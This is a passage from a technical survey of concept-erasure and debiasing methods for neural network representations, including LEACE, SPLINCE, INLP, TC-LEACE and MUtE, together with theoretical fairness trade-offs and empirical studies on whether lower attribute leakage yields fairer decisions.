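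The next table compares the three methods for which leakage was measured on BERT's representations of the biographies. The LEOPARD figures come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three rows come from a comparison by Simai and colleagues.

| Method | Gender probe accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
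| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Simai and colleagues' autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The autoencoder kept far more information about profession at the same level of leakage, even though its training used no profession labels. Simai and colleagues found a similar advantage with representations from three other language models.

The theory behind the autoencoder is harder to apply. Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together hide S from every classifier and preserve everything else. The proof assumes that everything worth preserving is independent of S, but in these biographies men and women differ in their professions. Training may also fail to reach either condition, and in practice leakage was slightly above the rate for always guessing the more common gender. Simulations suggested that small departures from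 independence do little harm. Simai and colleagues also warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### The practical case for editing

Editing representations takes little computation, especially with LEACE. Fitting LEACE requires only the means and covariances of the representations, which a computer can calculate in one pass through the data. Belrose and colleagues found it about 100 times faster than R-LACE. For a binary attribute, editing one person's representation takes one weighted sum and one subtraction. With the 768 numbers that BERT produces, that is about 1,500 multiplications, which is negligible compared with running BERT. Obliviator and the autoencoder take more computation because they require training additional networks, but these networks are small.

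Editing also leaves the original network intact. A hospital and a bank can use the same frozen network with different edits, and the developer can switch off an edit that turns out to do harm. But someone who has only the edited representations cannot compute the originals from them, because a projection discards part of each representation.

As with a fitted encoder, new applicants do not have to state their group. However, the developer needs access to the network's internal representations, which many commercial services do not provide. The developer also has to refit the edit if the network changes or the applicants come from a different population, since the group means may no longer match.

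Training a new head can cause further problems. Mogharabin and colleagues tested KINDER on hospital records. When they trained the whole network with the edit in place, accuracy was 92.0 percent and the gap between racial groups was 15.4 points. When they instead trained only a new linear head on the edited representations, accuracy fell to 80.6 percent and the gap was 22.5 points. The F1 score barely changed, from 45.5 to 44.7, so the new head may have traded one kind of error for another rather than lost much information. Still, most of the gain in fairness disappeared without retraining the whole network.

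### Erasing without attribute labels

All the methods above require S for the people whose data is used to fit the edit. A company may not have this information, or the law may not allow the company to collect it. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead of S uses what people write about themselves, which often mentions places, employers or qualifications.

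H-SAL adapts the earlier method SAL, which removes the directions of the representation Z that covary most strongly with the attribute labels. H-SAL replaces the labels with H, a vector that a language model computes from each person's self-description. It calculates the covariance of every number in Z with every number in H, finds the k directions of Z that covary most strongly with H, and projects them out. The developer can choose k without attribute labels by finding where the covariance drops sharply or by setting a limit on the loss of accuracy.

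Shao and colleagues tested H-SAL on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using a classifier that predicted whether readers had found an answer helpful. They inferred gender from users' display names and used it and the other attributes only to evaluate H-SAL. The gaps measure how unevenly the classifier recognised helpful and unhelpful answers from different groups, in percentage points averaged over three language models.

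| Attribute and website | No edit | SAL, using labels | H-SAL, using self-descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Reputation, Stack Overflow | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Engagement, English | 9.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

H-SAL matched or beat SAL in most cases, even though SAL had the labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that this is because a self-description contains many related clues, while a label such as "United States" is a coarse summary. But H-SAL also edited the representations more heavily, removing 50 directions while SAL removed only as many as the labels defined. Removing 50 random directions had little effect on most gaps, so the choice of directions mattered.

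H-SAL usually reduced accuracy more than SAL did. In the country test on Stack Overflow, accuracy fell from 67.4 to 65.1 percent with H-SAL and to 66.8 percent with SAL. Self-descriptions also mention expertise, which may be a legitimate reason to expect a helpful answer, but H-SAL cannot separate expertise from nationality or gender.

The method works only if self-descriptions reveal the attribute in a way that overlaps with how Z reveals it. The gender results show why a developer cannot assume this overlap. H-SAL reduced the gap by about a tenth on Super User and widened a very small gap on Stack Overflow. The researchers could see this only because they had inferred everyone's gender.

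## How removal loses useful information, and attempts to keep it

Removing gender or race from a network's representations usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Part of that loss follows from the fairness goal, so no method can avoid it. The rest arises because a method removes more information than the goal requires.

### The errors that parity requires

In the loan example, 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B are qualified. A lender that wants demographic parity has to make mistakes even if it knows exactly who is qualified. If it accepts 30 people from each group, it has to reject 20 qualified applicants in A and accept 10 unqualified ones in B. The error rates, 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B, add up to 0.30, which equals the difference between the base rates.

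Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that no classifier with demographic parity can do better. Each wrong acceptance pushes a group's selection rate up by one person, and each wrong rejection pushes it down by one. The distance between a group's base rate and its selection rate is therefore never larger than its error rate. One can get from A's base rate to B's in three steps: from A's base rate to its selection rate, from there to B's selection rate, and from there to B's base rate. The direct distance cannot exceed the sum of the three steps, so

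base-rate gap ≤ error rate in A + parity gap + error rate in B,

or, rearranged,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ base-rate gap − parity gap.

A lender who tolerates a parity gap of 0.10 will thus have error rates that add up to at least 0.20. The proof does not depend on how the classifier works, so the limit holds whether bias is reduced with a penalty on decisions, an adversary or a projection.

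The bound does not determine how errors are divided between the groups. Accepting 20 people from each group gives error rates of 0.30 in A and zero in B, while accepting 50 from each gives zero in A and 0.30 in B. At least one group must have an error rate of 0.15 or more. If B made up only 5 percent of applicants, a lender who cared about overall accuracy would accept half of each group. All the errors would fall on B, and the overall error rate would be 0.015. But Zhao and Gordon also find that if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar, hiding group membership helps to bring their error rates closer together.

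The bound is a minimum for total error, not for the error that fairness adds. The original loan classifier already has error rates of 0.15 and 0.12, a sum of 0.27, so reaching parity might raise the sum by as little as 0.03. The bound also treats the recorded labels as correct. If those labels understate how many people in B are qualified, some of the counted errors are correct decisions. The bound applies only to demographic parity, since equalized odds permits a perfect classifier.

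When base rates differ between groups, only a useless classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the same holds for representations. If a representation hides the group both among all applicants and among applicants with the same label, it contains nothing that helps to predict the label.

Requiring only approximate fairness lets representations keep some information about who is qualified. Suppose a set of representations covers a share u of qualified applicants and a share v of unqualified ones, in both groups. The shares of A and B that it covers then differ by 0.3 × (u − v), where 0.3 is the difference in base rates. If the developer lets those shares differ by up to 0.06, u and v can differ by up to 0.20. Matsui Smola and Smola work out the best possible trade-off and find that the more the base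 rates differ, the more fairness a developer must give up for the same predictive signal.

### When a probe learns the task as well

Removal can also destroy information that the network could have kept while still meeting the fairness goal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace this loss to the probe. INLP removes the direction that a probe uses to predict the attribute, and adversarial training uses a probe as the adversary. If the attribute is correlated with the task, the probe can also use task features, which the method then removes.

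Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use task features even when the attribute's own features already give perfect accuracy. They analyse probes that maximise the margin, which place the boundary as far as possible from the people closest to it. Logistic regression also tends towards such a boundary if trained long enough on groups that a straight line can separate.

Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is positive for women and negative for men, and the second is positive for nurses and negative for surgeons.

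| Person | Original | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 0.3) | (0.216, −0.288) |
| Woman, surgeon | (1, −0.3) | (0.504, −0.672) |
| Woman, nurse, weak gender signal | (0.4, 0.3) | (0, 0) |
| Man, nurse | (−1, 0.3) | (−0.504, 0.672) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −0.3) | (−0.216, 0.288) |
| Man, surgeon, weak gender signal | (−0.4, −0.3) | (0, 0) |

A probe that used only the first number would identify everyone's gender correctly, with the closest people 0.4 from its boundary. Training instead produces a probe with the slanted direction (0.8, 0.6), because it keeps everyone at least 0.5 away. The slant increases the minimum distance because the two people with weak gender signals both work in the profession more common for their gender.

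INLP then removes the slanted direction. The first woman's position along it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.98. Subtracting 0.98 × (0.8, 0.6) from (1, 0.3) leaves (0.216, −0.288).

Suppose a classifier labels people as nurses if the second number is positive. Before the edit, it ignored gender and classified all six people correctly. Afterwards, its labels depend on gender. It labels the two women with strong gender signals as surgeons and the two men with strong gender signals as nurses, whatever their professions. Refitting the classifier doesn't fix this, because no single threshold on what remains gets more than four of the six people right. A second round of INLP would remove the only direction left and give everyone (0, 0).

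Adversarial training can fail in a related way. Under some further assumptions, Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder that keeps part of the attribute can separate the task labels by a wider margin than one that removes all of it, without making the adversary any more accurate. Training then favours the first encoder, and the developer cannot tell from the adversary's accuracy that part of the attribute remains.

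### Testing removal on classifiers that need none

Kumar and colleagues propose a sanity check. If a classifier doesn't use an attribute, removing that attribute should not change how the classifier behaves. They apply the check to four tasks. The first is detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words such as "nobody" as the attribute. The next two use tweets. One is detecting mentions of other users, with gender as the attribute, and the other is detecting sentiment, with race as the attribute. The last is a synthetic task of detecting number words, with sentence length as the attribute.

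For each task, they trained a classifier on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the label. They then ran INLP on data in which the share of examples whose task label matched the attribute ranged from 50 percent (no correlation) to much higher.

On the synthetic task, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50 percent, no better than guessing, at every level of correlation. Accuracy fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, the classifier ended up no better than guessing at every level of correlation except 50 percent. On the tweets, any correlation left accuracy below 60 percent.

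Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy starts to fall can leave the classifier at its most dependent on the attribute being removed. On the synthetic task with labels matching in 80 percent of examples, accuracy dropped at about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit. In the example with nurses and surgeons, the classifier also depends on gender most after the first round, before the second round deletes everything.

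One test of adversarial training measured accuracy on cases where the usual correlation fails, such as happy tweets from a group whose tweets are mostly sad. If a classifier that ignores the attribute gets 80 percent of these right and the classifier being tested gets 60 percent, its "spuriousness score" is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. On the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On both tweet tasks, it made no significant difference. On the synthetic task, ordinary training gave a score of zero, and adversarial training raised it.

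These tests deliberately put removal at a disadvantage, since a classifier that already ignores the attribute can only get worse, whereas developers usually start with one that uses it. In the main INLP tests, Kumar and colleagues also kept the task classifier frozen, although a refitted one could have used whatever information was left. INLP did much less damage on the biographies. R-LACE hid gender from linear probes equally well there and lost almost no accuracy, so nearly all of that damage came from INLP's method rather than from the goal of removing gender.

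Some of the theory's assumptions favour removal, namely that the representation stores the task and the attribute in separate coordinates and that the attribute's own coordinates are enough to identify it. Removal still fails if the task features also predict the correct group for the people closest to the probe's boundary. Kumar and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the attribute has a single coordinate. A strong overall correlation between the task and the attribute makes the condition more likely to hold but does not guarantee it.

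Unlike most work on erasure, they count an edit as successful if it removes only features that would change if the attribute itself changed, and keeps features that are merely correlated with it. Linear guardedness does not make this distinction. If most nurses are women, a representation that encodes who is a nurse also contains information about gender, and an edit that aims for linear guardedness has to remove that information too. Such an edit can therefore lose some task information even when it works as intended.

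Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers who want fair decisions should constrain the classifier's predictions, which they consider better defined and easier to interpret than removing bias from representations. Constraining predictions works only if the developer also controls the classification head.

### Preserving the link to the task

Other researchers have tried to make removal more selective. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) call existing methods "overzealous" and estimate the task and attribute directions together. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) later introduced SPLINCE, which they called SPLICE in an earlier version, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

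Like LEACE, SPLINCE gives the groups the same mean representation, so no linear classifier can predict the attribute. It also leaves the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. Among the edits that do both, it changes the representations least. Such an edit exists unless the attribute and the task covary with the representation along the same line.

The table shows what LEACE and SPLINCE do to the second number, the nurse score, of the same six people.

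| Person | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Woman, nurse, weak gender signal | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Man, nurse | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Woman, surgeon | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Man, surgeon | −0.30 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Man, surgeon, weak gender signal | −0.30 | −0.23 | −0.26 |

LEACE uses the group means instead of a probe, so it avoids the slant that distorted INLP's result, and the old classifier still gets all six people right. But LEACE does weaken the task signal, lowering the nurses' average score from 0.30 to 0.26. SPLINCE keeps the average at 0.30.

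This advantage disappears if the developer refits the head. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once a linear head is refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). In the example, both edits remove the direction (8, 1), which runs from the men's mean to the women's. They keep only one quantity, t, which is eight times the second number, minus the first. It is 1.4 for the first woman and 3.4 for the male nurse. LEACE replaces each representation with t × (−0.069, 0.116), and SPLINCE replaces it with t × (0.059, 0.132). If its weights aren't penalised, a linear head can produce the same score from either.

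Regularisation gives SPLINCE an advantage over LEACE. SPLINCE produces a slightly longer vector (0.145 against 0.135), so a head can reach a given score with smaller weights and a smaller penalty. SPLINCE preserves no more information than LEACE, but it makes the information easier for a regularised or frozen head to use.

The classification results fit this explanation. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier projections on the biographies and other benchmarks, but the gains disappeared as they weakened the regularisation. When they retrained the head to predict all 28 professions, the methods were indistinguishable. Identical predictions produce identical gaps between groups, so a developer who refits an unregularised linear head has no reason to prefer one of these projections to another.

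SPLINCE is better suited to language models because developers normally keep the head, which turns the last representation into a choice of next word. Holstege and colleagues measured how strongly this choice depended on gender stereotypes and on factual information about gender. They report exponentiated regression coefficients, where 1 means no influence and a value below 1 means the influence is reversed. On Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE reduced the stereotype coefficient from 3.59 to 0.79, a slight reversal.

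The factual coefficient rose from 15.71 to 24.27, so the edit strengthened this influence rather than preserving it. On Llama 3 8B, the coefficient fell from 19.02 to 13.43. The model's behaviour can evidently change even when the covariance with a label stays fixed.

### Hiding the attribute within each label

In the table above, LEACE and SPLINCE give the male nurse a higher nurse score than either female nurse, although all three started at 0.30. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that some distortion of this kind is unavoidable. If the task and the attribute are associated, an edit that keeps a linear signal for the task can hide the attribute from linear classifiers among all people or among people with the same label, but not both.

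The loan example shows why. Suppose a linear score is 1 point higher for qualified applicants than for unqualified ones in the same group. If equally qualified people had the same average score across groups, base rates of 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B would make A's mean score 0.3 points higher than B's. An edit that equalises the means has to lower everyone in A by 0.3 points relative to B. A qualified applicant from A then scores only 0.7 points above an unqualified one from B, while a qualified applicant from B scores 1.3 points above an unqualified one from A.

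The comparisons that become harder are also more common. There are 50 × 80 = 4,000 ways to pair a qualified applicant from A with an unqualified one from B, but 20 × 50 = 1,000 ways to pair a qualified applicant from B with an unqualified one from A. He and colleagues use this pattern to predict the loss of accuracy from statistics that a developer can compute before editing anything. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, their predictions tracked the losses they measured.

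Their own method, TC-LEACE, instead equalises the groups' means within each label and lets the overall means differ. Fitting it requires people whose two labels are both known, but the fitted edit can be applied to a new case without either label. In the six-person example, it moves all three nurses to (0.13, 0.30) and all three surgeons to (−0.13, −0.30). Their nurse scores don't change, so the edit passes Kumar and colleagues' sanity check. The edited representation doesn't distinguish male nurses from female ones, but anyone who sees it can still guess that a nurse is probably a woman.

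He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88 percent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. After LEACE, attackers who tried to detect tubes from the edited representations did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, the attackers could still detect tubes. TC-LEACE recovered most of the performance that a linear classifier had lost to LEACE, and its leakage among patients with the same diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

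TC-LEACE suits developers who want equalized odds, though equalizing the means does not guarantee equal error rates. It is unsuitable for demographic parity because it is designed to keep the overall difference between the groups.

### What perfect erasure has to destroy

Linear methods leave nonlinear traces of the group, so they do not show how much information a perfect eraser could keep. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if the edited representation is independent of the group, the information it retains about the original cannot exceed H(X|S), the uncertainty that remains about a person's original representation once their group is known.

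Suppose the 200 loan applicants all have different representations and are equally likely to be drawn. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits of information, and identifying one whose group is known takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64. Perfect erasure therefore loses at least one bit. An edit loses exactly one bit if it pairs each applicant in A with one in B and gives each pair its own shared representation.

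How much accuracy falls when one bit is removed depends on which people share a representation. Both members of a pair get the same decision. Only 20 people in B are qualified, so at least 30 of the 50 qualified applicants in A have to be paired with someone unqualified, and the lender will be wrong about one person in each of those pairs. These 30 errors equal Zhao and Gordon's minimum. If the edit paired people at random, about 50 pairs would contain one qualified and one unqualified person, causing about 50 errors. The 20 extra errors come from ignoring the task, which concept erasure does on purpose so that the same representation can be used for many tasks.

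A partial eraser can keep more information, but only by revealing some about the group. In this example, keeping 7 bits would reveal at least 7 − 6.64 = 0.36 bits about the group.

The conditions for reaching the limit are strict. The paper assumes a finite set of representations, none of which occurs in more than one group. This is reasonable for word embeddings, since a language has a finite number of words, but a list of pairs gives no rule for an applicant who is not on it. When the groups do not match one to one, finding the best pairing is also computationally hard, and the paper's method relies on an approximation.

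### Training on counterfactuals instead

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the idea of pairing to continuous representations. It rotates the representations, reshapes each coordinate separately for each group so that it follows the same bell curve, and repeats this until the groups' distributions nearly match. A predictor guesses each new person's group to decide which reshaping to apply. Because the reshaping is reversible, a developer can also run a man's edited representation backwards through the women's version to get a counterfactual, an estimate of the representation he would have had as a woman.

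Counterfactuals can make a classifier fairer without erasing anything from its input. Saillenfest took 50,000 original representations, added a counterfactual with the same task label for each, and trained a classifier on all 100,000. Men and women are then equally common within each profession in the training data, so gender is much less useful for predicting profession. The table compares this method with training on erased representations, for gender in the biographies and race in the tweet sentiment task. The erasure and counterfactual experiments each had their own baseline. The gap is the combined gap in true positive rates.

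| Training data | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Gap | Tweets: accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (erasure experiment) | 80.0 | 0.164 | 75.8 | 0.156 |
| Erased with MUtE | 70.2 | 0.091 | 71.0 | 0.094 |
| Original (counterfactual experiment) | 78.3 | 0.171 | 75.8 | 0.155 |
| Original plus MUtE counterfactuals | 76.1 | 0.105 | 75.6 | 0.109 |

On the biographies, adding counterfactuals narrowed the gap almost as much as erasure did and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 9.8 for erasure. On the tweets, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 4.8. A cruder way of making counterfactuals, shifting each representation by the difference between the group means, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on the biographies and hardly changed the gap on the tweets.

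Counterfactuals preserved some of the accuracy by leaving a larger parity gap. On the biographies, erasure reduced the parity measure from 0.572 to 0.391, while counterfactuals reduced it only from 0.568 to 0.470. Men and women are unevenly distributed across professions, so by Zhao and Gordon's argument a classifier that moves closer to parity should make more errors. Counterfactuals are clearly better for a developer who wants equal true positive rates, but they do not prevent a head that someone else trains from using gender, because the representations still contain it.

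Older erasure methods sometimes do better than MUtE. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM were both more accurate than MUtE and left smaller gaps. On the biographies, they also left smaller gaps, but their accuracy was far lower than MUtE's, at 55.4 percent for FaRM and 51.2 percent for KRaM.

The counterfactuals can change more than gender. Saillenfest converted some of them back into text and found that 85 percent of the gendered words matched the intended gender, compared with 65 percent for the better of two simpler methods. But the text also drifted further from the original. In one biography, it changed "he" to "she" but also changed a college's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. MUtE can also shift the representation in roughly the opposite direction from the one intended if the predictor misidentifies a person's group.

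Unequal base rates also cause problems for MUtE, because it matches the counterfactuals to the other group's whole distribution, including its share of qualified people. In the loan example, half of group A is qualified, but only a fifth of its counterfactuals should look qualified. At least 30 of A's 50 qualified applicants would then have counterfactuals that look unqualified but keep the label "qualified". The classifier would train on these contradictory examples.

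## Whether cleaner representations give fairer decisions

Developers who remove gender or race from a representation usually want fairer decisions. Whether removal makes decisions fairer depends first on which fairness measure they want to improve.

### What independence guarantees

If the representation Z is independent of the protected attribute S, every decision made from Z satisfies demographic parity, but it can still violate equal opportunity. Suppose that, in the loan example, Z records only whether an applicant is among the 30 strongest in their own group. Z then contains no information about the applicant's group, and a lender who accepts those 30 from each group selects from both groups at the same rate. But A has 50 qualified applicants and B has 20, so the true positive rates are 30/50 = 0.60 in A and 20/20 = 1.00 in B.

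The same thing can happen when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a classifier has these error patterns:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A representation that contains only this classifier's decision reveals nothing about the group, yet the true positive rates differ by 0.20. Elazar and Goldberg state that on balanced data like theirs, a representation guarantees demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds if no classifier can predict the attribute from it. That condition guarantees only demographic parity.

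Equalized odds follows instead when Z is independent of S among people with the same true label. Qualified applicants from A and B then have the same distribution of Z, so any rule based on Z accepts them at the same rate. The same is true of unqualified applicants.

Both guarantees require complete independence. After partial removal, the remaining leakage only limits the maximum parity gap. A classifier with a gap of 0.30 has to change only when the best possible probe's balanced accuracy falls below 65 percent, so reducing leakage from 88 to 79 percent can leave its decisions unchanged.

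### Eight methods on two text tasks

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, measured both leakage and fairness in trained networks. They used two familiar datasets, one of tweets with dialect as the protected attribute and one of biographies with gender as the protected attribute. For each task they froze a pretrained text network and trained a small encoder and a head on top of it. They trained each of eight methods five times.

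Six of the methods appeared in earlier sections: ordinary training, INLP, adversarial training (here with three adversaries), FairBatch, the same team's group-specific loss, and the gated network with balanced training. The other two are contrastive methods, which compare pairs of examples in a batch. Their loss falls when examples with the same label have similar representations and rises when examples from the same group do. Training therefore separates happy tweets from sad ones while mixing the dialects. One version aims for demographic parity by mixing the groups across the whole batch. The other aims for equal opportunity by mixing them only among examples with the same label.

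In the table, fairness is 100 minus the combined gap in true positive rates, and leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe on the last hidden layer. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
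| Adversarial | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Gated | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Group-specific loss | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Contrastive, whole batch | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |

On the tweets, dialect could be predicted perfectly from the gated network's representation, because the gate is designed to add that information. The network's fairness score was 90.1. The whole-batch contrastive network had by far the lowest leakage but a lower fairness score, 88.1. FairBatch raised fairness by 29 points without reducing leakage.

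INLP raised fairness by 24 points, although leakage fell by only about one point. INLP leaves traces of dialect that the nonlinear probe could use but a linear classification layer could not, which may be why the decisions became fairer anyway. Shen and colleagues also trained each of INLP's classifiers on examples with a single label, so the projection targeted the differences that equal opportunity measures.

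On the biographies, the network with the least leakage was slightly less fair than the untreated one, with a fairness score of 84.3 compared with 85.1, though scores varied by about that much between runs. Shen and colleagues suspect that contrastive training works poorly with as many as 28 professions. When they repeated the test with fewer, the whole-batch version was competitive on two professions, nursing and surgery, but contrastive training gave the worst combination of accuracy and fairness on eight. Women made up 91 percent of the nurses and 15 percent of the surgeons, so an extreme gender imbalance is not enough to make the method fail.

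### How much the correlations show

Shen and colleagues also calculated a correlation that is positive when cleaner representations go with fairer decisions. It was 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies, and they concluded that there was no meaningful relationship.

These figures are less precise than they look. Shen and colleagues sorted the methods into five families, fitted normal distributions to the results of the runs, and drew 20,000 artificial samples from each family. These samples add no information beyond the 40 networks trained for each task. The correlation across the eight averages in the table is 0.10 for the tweets and −0.58 for the biographies. With eight points, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about −0.65 to 0.75 for the tweets and from about −0.91 to 0.21 for the biographies. Without the untreated network, the correlation for the tweets is −0.22.

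The tuning also makes a correlation between leakage and fairness hard to detect. Each method's settings were chosen by the accuracy and fairness of its decisions, so all seven treated networks scored between 84 and 91 for fairness on the tweets, whatever their leakage.

Gender could still be predicted from the cleanest network's representations with 76.3 percent accuracy. Guessing the more common gender in each profession would be correct for about 63 percent of the biographies in the training data. These results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a representation reveals no more about gender than the profession does.

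Equal opportunity was the only measure of the decisions, and making representations independent of the protected attribute does not guarantee it. Demographic parity might have given a different result. On the tweets, one network's leakage of 54.2 percent would limit its parity gap to 0.084 if no probe could do better, while every other network's leakage allowed a gap above 0.50. Freezing the text networks is another limitation, because fine-tuning them could have changed both leakage and fairness.

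The study therefore cannot establish that leakage and fairness are unrelated in general. It does show that a network can make fair decisions without a clean representation, as the gated network did on both tasks. It also shows that a developer cannot pick the fairer of two networks by comparing their leakage.

### Repairing only the head

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, made decisions fairer without changing the representation. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze its encoder and retrained the head. For each person, they picked someone from the other group with the same label and gave the head the midpoint of the two representations, (z₁ + z₂)/2. They made the original network's probabilities for the two people less extreme and trained the head to predict the average of the results.

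Features that separate the groups largely cancel at the midpoint, while features that the two people share remain. The head therefore has little chance to learn to use group membership. An extra penalty discourages the head's output from changing as the mixture moves from the midpoint towards either person. Once trained, the head makes decisions from each person's unmixed representation.

The method doesn't need recorded group membership. Du and colleagues trained a second network to exaggerate the bias, then guessed each person's group from that network's confidence. For example, if the network was very confident about someone with a favourable label, they assigned that person to the advantaged group. Using the true groups instead of the guesses improved the fairness results by about 10 percent on average.

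The table shows results for predicting which patients will use a lot of medical care, with race as the protected attribute. The parity ratio compares selection rates and is best at 1. The odds difference is the sum of the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates, and is best at 0.

| Network | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.862 | 0.866 | −0.210 |
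| Retrained head | 0.839 | 0.964 | −0.099 |
| Retrained last layer only | 0.837 | 0.971 | −0.076 |
| Adversarially trained encoder, retrained head | 0.826 | 0.971 | −0.085 |
| Encoder trained with an equalized odds penalty, retrained head | 0.834 | 0.980 | −0.049 |

The frozen encoder produces the same representations as before, so a probe would find the same leakage. Retraining the head still halved the odds difference, but it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. One comparison in the paper gives the parity ratio for this network as 0.936. Starting from an adversarially trained encoder slightly improved both fairness measures but lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points.

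Du and colleagues also used census data on income to check what the head had learned. They compared the direction in the representation that best predicts "male" with the one that best predicts the head's favourable decisions. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.272 to 0.075.

The odds difference is a weak measure because differences with opposite signs cancel. For the classifier with true positive rates of 0.90 and 0.70 and false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.50, the differences are −0.20 and 0.20, which add up to 0. Du and colleagues also got about two-fifths of the full improvement without any information about groups. When they assigned people to groups at random, the odds difference still improved to −0.163. They attribute this to random pairs that happened to contain people from different groups.

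### What happens when someone replaces the head

A repaired classification layer offers no protection once someone trains a new one. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov tested this on the biographies in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). They altered the training data in several ways and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language network similar to BERT, on each version. They then retrained only the classification layer.

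The bias figure in the table is the correlation, across professions, between the gender gap in true positive rates and the share of women in the profession. It is near 1 if the gaps closely follow stereotypes and 0 if they do not. Extractability measures how efficiently a probe can encode people's gender using the representation, so a higher figure means gender is easier to recover.

| Training data | Gender extractability | Bias, original head | Bias, retrained head |
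|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Examples discarded to balance each profession | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Examples repeated to balance each profession | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| First names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Discarding examples more than halved the bias, but gender remained almost as easy to extract, and most of the bias returned with the new head. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. When they trained a head on the balanced data without fine-tuning RoBERTa, the improvement was similar, with a correlation of 0.15. As in Du and colleagues' experiments, the decisions became fairer while the representation stayed the same.

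By contrast, removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to extract but hardly changed this measure of bias, with either head. Low extractability therefore does not ensure fair decisions, even after retraining.

Representations were more informative about bias in coreference resolution, which means working out which person or thing a word refers to. A biased network does better when "she" refers to a secretary than when it refers to a physician. Orgad and colleagues added copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped. This reduced extractability from 1.98 to 1.50 and the performance gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 to 2.30 points. When they retrained the head, the gap rose only to 3.67 points, compared with 6.07 for the network trained on unaltered data. Across all their coreference networks, extractability correlated strongly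 with bias. On the biographies the correlation was weaker, but it increased after they retrained the heads. This suggests that leakage is a better guide to how biased a future head may be than to how biased the current one is.

### From pretrained representations to applications

Many developers start with a pretrained language network, so cleaning its representations once could in principle make many applications fairer. Researchers often distinguish intrinsic bias, measured in the pretrained network, from application bias, measured in the finished system's decisions. Intrinsic bias is different from leakage and usually means stereotyped associations, such as "nurse" being closer to "woman" than to "man".

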